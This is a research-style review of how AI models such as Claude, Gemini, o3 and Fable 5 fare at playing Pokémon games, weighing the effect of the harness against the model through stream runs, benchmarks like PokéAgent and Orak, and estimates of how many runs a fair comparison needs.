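Two commenters disagree about how lucky Opus 4.7 was not to have Dig in its team. One lists Dig among the worst traps for every Claude so far. The other thinks Dig would have wasted time without ending the run, because Opus 4.7 had good notes on the puzzles and solved them again quickly when it had to. The evidence favors the second view, since Opus 4.7 did repeat the puzzles. Still, it was quicker than earlier models to leave a dungeon when things went badly, and Dig makes leaving easy, so a second run with Dig could have taken much longer. We also can't tell from one finish how often Opus 4.7 would succeed.

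### After the finish

Bradshaw and his friend wrote their post as a farewell to Claude's attempts at Red, and there seems to be no public record of a newer Claude playing the game in this harness since May 2026. Anthropic's next Pokémon showcase used a different game and set-up, with Claude Fable 5 playing FireRed from screenshots alone, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. A Fable 5 run of Red in the Opus 4.7 harness would have continued the series and probably given viewers the first two Claude finishes they could compare.

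## Gemini runs with the harness frozen and then reduced

On the Claude stream, the model changed while the harness stayed roughly the same. On the Gemini stream, Zhang used only Google's models and changed the harness. He completed it, left it unchanged for a whole playthrough of Pokémon Blue, and removed most of his own tools over the following year. It is hard to tell from this series how much the harness matters, because a newer Gemini often arrived at about the same time as a new harness.

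### The second run on Blue

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue for the second time in 406.5 hours, or just under 17 days.

| | First run | Second run | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours** | 813 | 406.5 | 2.0 |
| **Actions** | about 106,500 | 36,801 | 2.9 |
| **Seconds per action** | 27 | 40 | 0.7 |

Adding the actions missing from the first run's counter would raise the ratio in actions to just over 3. The second run took fewer but slower actions, probably in part because Gemini could use the pathfinder from the start, and pathfinder calls take time without counting as actions. The newer model may also have reasoned longer before each move, or Google's servers may have been busier. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* put the first run's 800 hours in its headline, and a run half as long would have been less newsworthy.

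Zhang did not change the harness during the second run. He promised on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck, and warned that he might take weeks to decide that this had happened. In that case, he would improve the harness and start over.

This rule makes the finish more convincing, because nobody rescued Gemini on the way. But a failed attempt would have led to better tools and a new run, so we can't tell from one finish how often Gemini would complete the game with the frozen harness. The only attempt he is known to have abandoned began on May 17 and ended after five days for an unrelated reason, the restart alongside Claude 4.

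### Why the time halved

The halved time can't be attributed to the harness alone. The first run used the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second used the May release. The prompt for the second run also told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game.

The first run also includes the time Zhang spent building the tools. Gemini started on March 28 and got the pathfinder on April 14, so it played for 17 of its 35 days without one. It also spent hours on the boulders in Victory Road before Zhang wrote the boulder helper. In the second run, Gemini finished the game in about the time it had first taken to get into the Rocket Hideout.

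To fill the four-cell table, we would like to see the March model in the finished harness and the May model in the old one. The old harness is hard to define because it changed almost every week. Running the March model in the finished harness would be easier. The repository that Karten and colleagues published for *Continual Harness* includes the harness from Zhang's runs, so someone could try it if Google still offers the March model.

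One viewer who compared the two runs thought that the newest models of that spring, including the May Gemini, were only somewhat better at Pokémon than the ones before. If so, most of the difference between the runs came from the tools. The viewer's impression fits the Claude stream, where Claude 4 got no further than Claude 3.7, but it is not a measurement.

The tools did little to fix some of Gemini's other weaknesses. In the second run it needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, with a team that had trained less than the first run's. After some defeats it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to the Elite Four. It also lost one attempt when the Champion was down to his last Pokémon, because it didn't revive its only strong one with an item, as it had done shortly before.

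Gemini forgot that it could fly, which is a failure of long-run coherence. The boulder helper may have hidden how serious this was, because without it a needless return to Victory Road could have delayed Gemini by days or even ended the run.

### Gemini starts writing the tools

After Blue, Zhang stopped writing specialists such as the pathfinder for Gemini. *Continual Harness* (2026), by Karten and colleagues including Zhang, describes the change. Gemini instead received general tools for defining helpers with their own prompts, running code, saving scripts for later use and editing a notepad.

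It first played this way on Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, in hard mode, and beat the Elite Four in August 2025. The model was presumably still 2.5 Pro, since Gemini 3 Pro came out only in November. Gemini kept editing its tools throughout the run, mostly a few helpers for navigation and battles. During its attempts at the Elite Four, the prompt for its battle adviser went through at least 14 versions, growing, shrinking and growing again, until a "master" helper delegated individual checks to other helpers.

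Gemini needed about 18 tries to become Champion. The last version of the battle prompt dates from turn 160,511, more than four times the length of the second run on Blue. Both the game and the help Gemini received changed between these runs, so we can't tell how many of the extra turns came from losing the prepared helpers.

In Pokémon Crystal, which it finished in late 2025, Gemini wrote out a truth table showing which combination of switches opened which door in a puzzle. It also found a loophole in the rules for pressing buttons and turned it into a reusable tool for entering longer sequences. But it was still stuck on the switch puzzle for days because it had skipped a conversation with the hint it needed.

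### The tool that never ran

The Yellow Legacy run also shows how a tool that the model writes for itself can go wrong. On August 29, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant, a building in the east of the region. It kept overshooting entries in a menu, so it wrote a script to pick the right button and deleted an older script to make room. It wrote in its permanent notes that it had to use the new tool and trust its output.

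The harness ran such a script only if the reply had the word "tool" in the field for buttons. Gemini put "Down" there instead, so the harness ignored the script and pressed Down, and Gemini treated this as the script's advice. It sent the same reply 842 times, and the loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

Players can't fly to the Power Plant in this game, so no script could have helped. Gemini worked this out when the cursor came back to the town where it had started. The menu lists only about a dozen places, so if each press moved the cursor, it must have gone round the list dozens of times by then. During the loop, Gemini regularly wrote that it was checking its assumptions and guarding against confirmation bias.

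The harness was partly at fault, because its format was easy to get wrong and it evidently gave no clear error message. But Gemini gave itself the instruction to trust the tool, and that instruction had the same effect as the false notes on the Claude stream. Karten and colleagues also found that Gemini mostly wrote new tools within the first 50 to 200 turns of getting stuck. After 500 turns, it stopped writing them and repeated itself, so its ability to make tools was least useful in long stalls.

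### Blue again, with less help

Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue in a much weaker harness. According to notes on the Twitch stream, Zhang had removed the minimap, the prepared pathfinder, the boulder helper and the precomputed data on which tiles the character can walk on. Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its way.

Viewers of the Claude stream called this harness comparable to Claude's. The two are comparable for the map and the boulders, but they help with different parts of a short walk.

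| | Gemini, mid-2025 | Gemini, early 2026 | Claude, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map of explored areas** | Yes | No | No |
| **Walkable tiles on the screen** | Labelled by type | Not worked out in advance | Marked on the screenshot |
| **Route-finding** | Pathfinder | Scripts that Gemini writes | Navigator, written by Hershey |
| **Boulder puzzles** | Prepared helper | No prepared helper | No helper |

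Gemini's harness may even have given the model less information about walkable tiles than the other harness did. A search script needs a grid of open and blocked tiles. If the harness doesn't supply one, the model has to transcribe it from the screenshot, and if it misreads a wall as open, the script can plan a route through it. By 2026 Zhang had removed much of the game data that had substituted for the screenshot in 2025, so the new finish is better evidence about Gemini's vision than the old ones.

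The accounts of this run don't give the version of Gemini, the number of steps or the hours. Given the date, it was probably a Gemini 3 model. If so, the finish doesn't show that the removed tools were unnecessary in 2025, because a better model may have made up for their removal. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro in the reduced harness would test whether they were needed.

### Where the 173 hours belong

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten et al.) mentions that Gemini 3 Pro completed a game in 173 hours, but the sentence doesn't name the game or the harness. The run could be either the Crystal finish or the Blue run with the reduced harness.

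Gemini 3 Pro certainly finished Crystal in the harness where it wrote its own helpers. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* puts that run at 17 days, or about 408 hours. A discussion of Zhang's account, *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, quotes him on "long spans of downtime" when the model was overloaded. If the 173 hours cover only time in play, downtime would have to make up more than half of the 17 days. The 17 days also include the fight with a hidden boss after the main story, so the 173 hours might end at an earlier point in the game.

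The date fits Blue better, since the revision of the paper that includes this figure is from March 17, 2026. The sentence also compares the finish with Claude Opus 4.6's run on Red, which is practically the same game. But *Continual Harness*, which Zhang co-wrote, came out two months later, and its list of finished games stops at Crystal.

If the 173 hours are for Blue, Gemini 3 Pro finished the game more than twice as fast as 2.5 Pro had, with far less help, so the improvement in the model must have outweighed the loss of the tools. If they are for Crystal, they are not evidence about the effect of removing tools from Blue.

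### Whose work is a script?

The notation Y(model, harness) treats the two as separate. Once the model writes part of the harness, a stronger model also gets better tools. Call the tools that an older model writes T(old) and those that a newer one writes T(new), with both starting from the same basic harness. The difference in progress between the two is then

[Y(new, T(old)) − Y(old, T(old))] + [Y(new, T(new)) − Y(new, T(old))]

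The left bracket measures how much better the newer model plays with the same tools, and the right bracket measures how much its own tools add. To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter would have to give the newer model the older one's scripts and stop it from editing them.

One argument for counting the scripts as the model's ability is that Gemini noticed the need for them, wrote the code and had to deal with the results. A person who draws a map while working through a hard maze gets credit for the map. The main objection to the pathfinder had been that Zhang needed to know where Gemini would stall, and that no longer applied.

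*Continual Harness* supports this view with an experiment. Periodically, a second call to the same model checks recent play for loops and failed tool calls, then rewrites the prompt, helpers, scripts and notes without restarting the game. Karten and colleagues compared this setup with a minimal harness that supplies only screenshots, a text map of the visible tiles and buttons. The runs covered the first three Gyms of Pokémon Emerald and lasted up to 24 hours, with at least three runs per combination.

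| Model | Minimal harness | Self-revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash-Lite** | 20%, $11 | 3 to 13%, same cost or more |

The Flash figure comes from the runs that started with tools from an earlier run, and its results varied a lot. The strongest model gained and the weakest lost, as we would expect if writing good tools is an ability of the model. The strongest model's route-finding scripts also improved during play. Its routes were at first nearly 50 percent longer than the best possible ones, but soon less than 10 percent longer.

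A weak model might still gain if its bad edits were filtered out. *Continual Harness* applies each edit immediately. *Self-Harness* (2026), a paper on coding tasks and everyday tasks in apps, describes a system that adopts a model's edits only after checking that they don't lower its scores. With the model and its tools held fixed, scores rose in all nine combinations of model and test. One model's score rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent, and the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B had the largest relative gain. But those tasks are short and easy to repeat, while a bad edit in a Pokémon run may do its damage thousands of steps later.

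One argument against crediting the model is that once Gemini has written a breadth-first search, ordinary code finds the routes, just as it does in Claude's navigator. The search is a standard textbook algorithm, so writing it doesn't take weeks of coherent thought, and afterwards the model no longer has to keep to a long detour by itself. The developer also decides whether the model may run code and what that code can read. Claude apparently wasn't allowed to run code on its stream, so comparing the two finishes still means comparing two harnesses.

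Zhang also stayed involved. Karten and colleagues describe the runs through Crystal as a mix of human and model work, in which people watched the stream, rewrote the main prompt and fixed recurring faults between runs.

It seems fair to credit the model with its scripts when judging what it can get done, since people who use these systems for real work usually let them write code. Scripts are weaker evidence of coherence than a plan the model itself kept track of for days, though maintaining them also takes some coherence. In the Pokémon Red experiment, some runs started with working helper scripts from an earlier run and could change them. The models mostly replaced these with new ones that worked less well, and Karten and colleagues attribute a drop in progress to this. But in their main text, the same runs are ahead at every milestone, so it is unclear how much replacing the scripts hurt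 progress.

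## Different models in the same harness

When several models play in one harness, any difference in their progress must come from the models or from luck. Few people have tried this with Pokémon. A hobbyist tested three models on the opening of Red, Zhang raced two versions of Gemini through Crystal, and two teams of researchers built benchmarks that test many models on the game as far as the first Gym. These comparisons are easier to interpret than the streams, but only Zhang's race lasted for weeks, and a shared harness may still suit one model best.

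### Three models in a harness built around Claude

*Research Notes* started from Hershey's published basic harness. Claude 3.7 played in it first, and the anonymous experimenter rewrote the prompt and added features where Claude had trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then played in essentially the same harness, apart from differences in how data was presented to suit each model.

Some of the additions, such as the coordinates, the coloured tiles and the critic, came from the streams. Others were new. The model could attach a permanent label to a spot on the map, such as where a door led, and the harness then printed the label on the screenshot. This kept the models from losing a Pokémon Center they had already found, but a wrong label on bare ground could distract a model for hundreds of actions. The harness also coloured the tiles that the model had visited, to encourage it to explore new ones.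 The colours did little until the prompt told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up to try another. Claude then searched Viridian Forest, a maze before the first Gym, fairly methodically, but lost confidence just short of the exit.

Every 2,000 steps cost about $30 and took a few hours. In that many steps, a typical model could choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town, or make a decent attempt at Viridian Forest. Because of the cost, the experimenter chose to study what helped the models rather than let them keep playing, so the comparison covers only the start of the game.

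Running different models in the same harness produced no clear winner. The experimenter wouldn't rank Claude above Gemini, because Claude's vision was so poor, but wasn't convinced that Gemini played meaningfully better. Any real advantage for Gemini might come down to recognizing the small tree that Claude couldn't pick out. A reader replied that Gemini sometimes identifies the right tree from a screenshot, while Claude never does.

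o3 played some of the best Pokémon in the trial. On one of several attempts it walked straight to the staircase in the opening room, and it was the only model that ever did. It also remembered how the story begins and reached the choice of a first Pokémon about as fast as possible. But then it became convinced that the balls on the table were two tiles to the left of where they really were. It spent hundreds of actions talking to the professor and the rival, and picked up a Charmander it didn't want. The experimenter doubted that o3 would ever drop such a belief without something drastic, such as wiping its whole context when it had spent 1,000 steps in one place.

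The experimenter also noticed that o3 was unusually good, perhaps too good, at keeping track of a long context, but much worse at abandoning a belief that the screen contradicted. The other two models had the same critic and summaries, so this difficulty probably came from the model. Karten and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT models, which stuck to poor plans for hours or days. Their Claude models tended to follow false information once it had entered the context, and their Gemini models went back and forth between conflicting goals. They don't give counts, so these are only impressions.

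Weaker models fail in a more basic way. Another reader had been testing models on FireRed, mostly the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made bad plans but carried them out tolerably, whereas Flash often failed even when given a correct plan. It once worked out that a character was standing below it, so it decided to walk up.

### The race through Pokémon Crystal

Zhang ran the only same-harness comparison that covers a whole game. A day after he wrote up his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro in his harness, he started a race on the stream in which it and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Crystal at the same time, as he explains in *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

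Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but sources disagree on how far 2.5 Pro got. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, 2.5 Pro had four of the game's 16 badges when 3 Pro had finished everything. Aigazine reports that both models beat the hidden boss, 3 Pro after about 24,178 turns and 2.5 Pro after about 42,108. 80aj (2025) reports that 3 Pro needed half the turns and 60 percent fewer tokens, and that 2.5 Pro went in loops around the Olivine Lighthouse.

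The four-badge account seems more likely for the race itself, because players usually reach that lighthouse soon after the fourth badge. In that case, 42,108 may be the number of turns 2.5 Pro had played so far, not the number it took to finish. At the 40 seconds per action that 2.5 Pro had averaged on Blue, 17 days of play come to about 36,700 actions, which is fairly close to that count. Alternatively, 2.5 Pro may have kept playing after the race and finished the game.

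The size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead therefore depends on the source. By Aigazine's figures, it was 1.7 times as efficient as 2.5 Pro in turns. Quantum Zeitgeist gives a projection in which 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens, against 17 days and 1.88 billion for 3 Pro, a ratio of four in time and eight in tokens. But 2.5 Pro's four badges in 17 days would become 16 in 68 days at the same rate, so the projection seems to assume a constant pace. Runs don't progress that steadily, as Claude's four weeks in the Cinnabar mansion showed. Zhang also reported that overloaded servers delayed 3 Pro much more often than 2.5 Pro, so the comparison in days understates 3 Pro's lead.

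In its winning run, Gemini 3 Pro was more coherent than 2.5 Pro mainly in noticing its own mistakes. In the eighth Gym, the player has to push boulders through holes in the floor, and the facts from game memory did not show which boulders had already fallen. Gemini 3 Pro was stuck in a loop until it checked the screenshot and corrected itself. It also usually noticed when it had called a tool wrongly, which 2.5 Pro often did not. Its planning improved less. It lost hours by assuming that the in-game radio worked with left and right when it needed up and down. It also often realised that it should reorder its team but put this off until a battle had started.

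The harnesses were not fully identical because both models could write their own tools, so some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead may come from its scripts. Each model also had only one run. A gap of 12 badges is probably not due to chance, but a 1.7-fold gap in turns could be.

### PokéAgent: swapping the model, then the harness

Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent benchmark to separate the harness from the model. They describe each system by five features: how it represents the game to the model, its tools, its memory, the feedback the model gets on its own decisions, and any extra training. Every system plays the same part of Pokémon Emerald, from the start to the first Gym badge, with 15 milestones along the way. The researchers can change the model while keeping the harness fixed, or the reverse.

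In their own harness, a central model call plans a route through the story and assigns tasks to helpers. One helper fights battles, one works out why the player is stuck, and one checks that the player has completed a goal before moving on. Ordinary code finds routes, as in Claude's navigator. The game keeps running while the model responds, so even a good answer loses time if it is slow.

Of the five frontier models tested in this harness, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about two hours and 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but it was much slower and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 was between them in both time and cost.

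| Player | Help | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|---|
| **Best human speedrunner** | None | 18 min |
| **Heatz, competition winner** | Small neural networks, trained on scripts that a language model wrote | 40 min |
| **Average human** | None | 1 h 22 min |
| **Deepest, competition entry with Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Guidebook, pathfinding, short memory | 2 h 4 min |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Researchers' harness | about 2 h 24 min (mean) |
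| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Researchers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

In the competition that the researchers ran in 2025, the team Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash in its own harness and finished about 20 minutes faster than the winning model in the researchers' harness, which was newer. Deepest gave the model a guidebook for each milestone, with advice such as which first Pokémon does well against the first Gym, and pictures of the buildings it had to find. The memory tool kept only the last ten turns, so the long-term plan was in the guidebook and the model needed little coherence of its own. Comparing one entry with an average of several runs gives thin evidence, but it suggests that on a short stretch of the game, a good harness can make up for using a model one generation older.

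The most relevant comparison for coherence is between the researchers' harness and three ready-made programming harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The programming harnesses received the same kind of game state and had a pathfinding tool, but they lacked the researchers' separate memory, written goals and checks. The same frontier models that finished in the researchers' harness lost coherence in these, often because they were wrong about how far they had got in the story. Both setups had navigation help, so the difference must come mainly from memory and feedback. Further runs that add one of these at a time would be needed to tell which matters. Karten and colleagues also had an interest in their own harness doing well, and nobody had adapted the programming tools to a game.

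The battle-only part of the benchmark gives more exact figures. On its own, Gemma3-1B, a tiny, freely downloadable model, had an estimated 29 percent chance of beating a random opponent. With a harness that turns the battle into text and searches ahead through moves, its chance rose to 53 percent. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71 percent with direct prompting, so the harness more than halved the gap between the two. We don't know how much the same harness would have helped Gemini 3 Flash. The result looks like the opposite of the Emerald trials in *Continual Harness*, where the weakest model did worse once it could revise its own tools. The likely explanation is that a weak model benefits from finished tools but can't write good ones.

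The researchers' description of the rival systems deserves some caution. They write that the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams had no explicit mechanism for the model to evaluate its own decisions, although the Claude and Gemini streams both had critics in 2025. Google DeepMind helped to fund the project, and entrants received credit for using Gemini. This doesn't show that the harness favours Gemini, but it is a reason to test the same five models in somebody else's harness.

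### Orak: fifteen models and four agent designs

The Orak benchmark holds the harness fixed more strictly but covers even less of the game. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games, including Pokémon Red. The models received the game as text: their location, team, bag, the state of any battle and the words on the screen. They could press buttons or call higher-level tools. Each model was scored by the share of 12 story events it triggered, up to and including the defeat of Brock, the first Gym Leader.

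| Player | Score (%) | Events out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 88.9 ± 4.8 | 10.7 |
| **Human beginners** | 86.1 ± 12.7 | 10.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 83.3 ± 0.0 | 10.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 9.0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 63.9 ± 19.2 | 7.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 38.9 ± 9.6 | 4.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 27.8 ± 9.6 | 3.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 16.7 ± 14.4 | 2.0 |
| **o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and six small open models** | 0.0 | 0.0 |

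The averages come from a handful of runs. If Claude had three runs, its mean and spread would only fit results of nine, nine and five events. Two of its runs would then have matched DeepSeek-R1, and one bad run would account for the whole gap between the two models. The gap between Claude and Gemini is a little more reliable, since Gemini apparently reached ten events every time.

This gap can't be due to vision, because the models received only text. When Park and colleagues added screenshots, Claude's score rose to 72.2 percent, while Gemini's did not change and GPT-4o's rose by less than three points. So Claude 3.7 was probably somewhat behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning or planning too, not only in recognizing the hard-to-see tree.

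The researchers ran GPT-4o with four agent designs. It scored 33.3 percent when it simply chose an action, and the same when it planned first. Having it reflect on its last action gave 36.1 percent, and combining reflection with planning gave 38.9. The most elaborate design added two thirds of an event to the score, whereas replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added six. This comparison tests only part of the harness, because the four designs differ just in what the model writes before it acts. The text description of the game and the tools stayed the same, and on the streams those seem to have mattered most. A small Llama model scored zero with all four designs.

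### Why "same" does not mean "neutral"

A harness can favour the model its developer tested it with. Park and colleagues chose each game's default design by checking which one worked best for GPT-4o, then used that design for every model. This may explain why o3-mini scored zero on Pokémon, since it beat GPT-4o on several of the other games. Perhaps it handled the tools badly or was just bad at Pokémon.

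The four-cell notation from the beginning of the report makes the bias easier to see. Suppose a developer has tuned a harness H(A) on model A, and somebody else has taken equal care to tune H(B) on model B. Then A's lead in its own harness is

Y(A, H(A)) − Y(B, H(A)) = [Y(A, H(A)) − Y(B, H(B))] + [Y(B, H(B)) − Y(B, H(A))]

The left bracket compares the models when each has a harness that suits it. The right bracket is what B loses by playing in a harness tuned for A. If tuning helps at all, this loss is positive and A's lead looks bigger than it should. Because this bias favors A, a win for B inside H(A) is more trustworthy than a win for A.

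Zhang had developed his harness around 2.5 Pro, so any leftover tuning in the Crystal race probably helped that model, but it still lost. The hobbyist's trial is slight evidence in Gemini's favor for the same reason, since Claude at best matched Gemini in a harness that began as Claude's and was developed around Claude's mistakes. In Orak, we can trust that GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude all played better than GPT-4o. Their order among themselves is less certain, because the researchers didn't tune the design on any of them. The PokéAgent result is the hardest to judge, because the winning model comes from a company that supported the project.

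A model's score can depend heavily on a part of the harness that has nothing to do with the game, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar 2D games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the gap is nearly as wide, 62.7 against 98.6 percent. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports compared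 the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair comparison because every model gets the same minimal interface. That's reasonable, but a model trained to rely on its hidden reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything down. Reporting two scores, as ARC Prize now does, is probably the best solution. One measures how the model performs with an interface that wasn't designed for it, and the other how it performs with its developer's help.

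Another solution is to use almost no harness, which leaves little to tune. VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes Pokémon Red, gives models only a basic one. A reader of the hobbyist's trial preferred this approach, arguing that quick and cheap progress through Red with so little help would be a sign of real improvement. But when every model fails, as on Emerald without a harness, the test can't rank them. Testing with so little help also favours models with good vision.

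### How long, and how many runs

Most of these tests are too short to say much about coherence over weeks.

| Comparison | Stretch of game | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| **Hobbyist's trial** | Opening of Red | Hours |
| **Orak** | Red, to the first badge | Up to a step limit |
| **PokéAgent** | Emerald, to the first badge | About 2 to 21 hours |
| ***Continual Harness* trials** | Emerald, to the third badge | Up to 24 hours |
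| **Crystal race** | Whole game | 17 days |

Gemini 3 Flash's average run on Emerald lasted about 0.6 percent as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run on Blue. Orak stops at Brock, just before Mt. Moon, where the Claude stream first got stuck for days. A model can do well on either benchmark without having to recover from a false note that has been in its memory for a week. The PokéAgent runs do test some coherence, because the harness typically condenses the history after about 20 turns, and the programming harnesses failed on this stretch. Of the five comparisons, though, only the race tests coherence over weeks, and it has one run per model.

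The LessWrong estimate from 2025 was that at least ten full playthroughs would be needed. A rough calculation supports it, if it means ten for each model. Let s be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the finishing time, and d the natural logarithm of the ratio between two models' typical times. An experimenter needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

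Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run on Emerald took 3.2 times as long as its fastest, which suggests that s would be about 0.5 if those were the extremes of five runs, or about 0.7 if there were only three. The table uses 0.5, and using 0.7 would roughly double its numbers.

| How much faster one model really is | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| **3 times** | 4 |
| **2 times** | 9 |
| **1.5 times** | 24 |

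Ten runs per model would therefore be enough to detect a twofold difference, but usually not a smaller one. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17 days per game, 20 runs one after another would take 340 days, close to the year the LessWrong post predicted. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same. In the forum discussion *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a reader priced Gemini 3 Pro's 1.88 billion tokens at $22,560. That estimate is too high because it charges every token at the rate for text the model writes, and most of the tokens in such a run are text it reads. Even at a quarter of that price, 20 runs would cost more than $100,000. Removing the tuning bias would double the cost, since each model would also have to play in the other's harness.

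Repeated runs would also show how reliably a model finishes. One finish in one attempt is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Ten finishes in ten attempts would raise that lower bound to 74 percent.

Cheaper tests lose part of what makes a playthrough interesting. Starting from saved games in places like the Rocket Hideout would allow many short runs for the price of a long one, but the models would have somebody else's notes, or none. A reader who had built a harness for text adventures reported much the same problems as in Pokémon, at lower cost and without the difficulties of vision. Text adventures would make it easier to test memory alone, but a model would still have to play one for weeks to build up the old summaries and half-true notes that made the first Claude run fail.

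## Runs with almost no harness, and runs where the harness does most of the work

Until 2026, models with almost no harness made little progress in Pokémon games. On VideoGameBench, the best frontier models completed less than 1 percent of Pokémon Crystal from raw screenshots, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. In June 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Fable 5 had finished a whole game this way. Three months later, a developer relied mostly on the harness instead. His model can't see the screen or write a sentence, but it finished Pokémon Red by picking from lists of options that another model kept revising.

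### What Anthropic published

According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". FireRed is the Game Boy Advance remake of Red, with the same region and nearly the same story but a larger, more detailed picture. According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game.

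Anthropic did not publish the harness code, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters most, because one finish in one try would mean much more than one finish in ten. The step count matters because a very long run can get past some obstacles by chance, as Opus 4.5 did in the Cinnabar mansion.

The announcement doesn't explain how the model kept track of the game either, though the harness must have kept notes or summaries. Anthropic does report that Fable 5 makes good use of its own notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, letting the model store files improved its performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. A minimal harness can therefore still include a tool that helps this model a lot.

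Anthropic adds that previous Claude models struggled with FireRed even with helpful tools, but doesn't name the models or the tools. Most of the public information about earlier Claude models covers Red, which Opus 4.7 had finished a month before with a navigator and marked tiles. Nobody outside the company can tell how Opus 4.7 would have done on FireRed.

### An independent attempt

Qingze Hu, a developer and Pokémon fan, built a harness of about 800 lines to check the claim. Hu had already examined nine open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found that only one gave the model only screenshots. Some others were described as doing the same but also sent coordinates from game memory, and in one the screenshot never reached the model.

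Hu's harness, the screenshots-and-notes one from the discussion of memory, summarises the history every 20 steps. Fable 5 had only two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for overwriting the notes. The harness helped in small ways, such as waiting until the picture stopped changing before taking a screenshot. Its prompt also gave general advice, such as trying something different after a few failures.

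Hu ran Fable 5 once, on July 13, 2026, on a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, and stopped it at 2,000 steps.

| Milestone | Step | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| **First Pokémon chosen, first fight won** | 72 | $1.58 |
| **First errand finished** | 278 | $7.24 |
| **Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten** | 679 | $21.85 |
| **Arrival in Pewter City** | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| **First badge** | 1,785 | $65.40 |
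| **End of the run, on the road to Mt. Moon** | 2,000 | $73.50 |

This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play from pictures alone, but the run covers only one of the eight badges and stops just before the cave where Claude 3.7 got lost. Hu thinks finishing the game is a question of budget, and expects a full game to take tens of thousands of steps and cost a low four-figure sum.

That estimate is shaky. Hu based it on the game clock, which had advanced only about 19 minutes of a 25-hour playthrough after 2,000 steps. At that rate, a full game would take about 158,000 steps and $5,800. Hu later judged that the same 2,000 steps had covered roughly 10 percent of the story, which gives 20,000 steps and about $735. The clock reading is also odd, because the session lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes and Hu says the game kept running while the model was thinking. Neither estimate allows for long stalls,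 which took up most of the steps on the Claude stream.

### The parcel

While preparing the logs for publication, Hu noticed that Fable 5 had written down events before they happened. The first errand in the game is to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City and take it to Professor Oak. Fable 5 wrote this plan in its notes at step 78, naming the item and the town, but the shop clerk didn't hand over the parcel until step 219. At step 78 it also wrote that its rival would choose a Charmander, which he did at the next step.

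The parcel is the best evidence, because its name could not have come from the screen. The place names are also evidence, since the screen showed them all in Chinese while the model's notes and reasoning used the English names, including "Viridian" 304 times. Hu doesn't claim that the model's written reasoning shows what happens inside it, and the argument doesn't depend on that.

Fable 5's prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Zhang had given Gemini a similar instruction for its second run on Blue. Fable 5 treated its predictions as guesses and checked them against the screen, so the instruction may reduce the harm from false memories, though it can't remove the memories themselves. Hu points out that recognising a health bar takes some prior knowledge, so a strict ban on using it would make the game unplayable.

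Memorised knowledge can also make a model look more coherent than it is. A model that loses its plan when the harness summarises the history can write the same plan again from what it learned in training. This fails if the model also loses track of what it has already done. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu describes a run with the same harness and game in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overwrote its notes and lost the record that it had already delivered the parcel. It knew the story, so it planned to fetch the parcel again.

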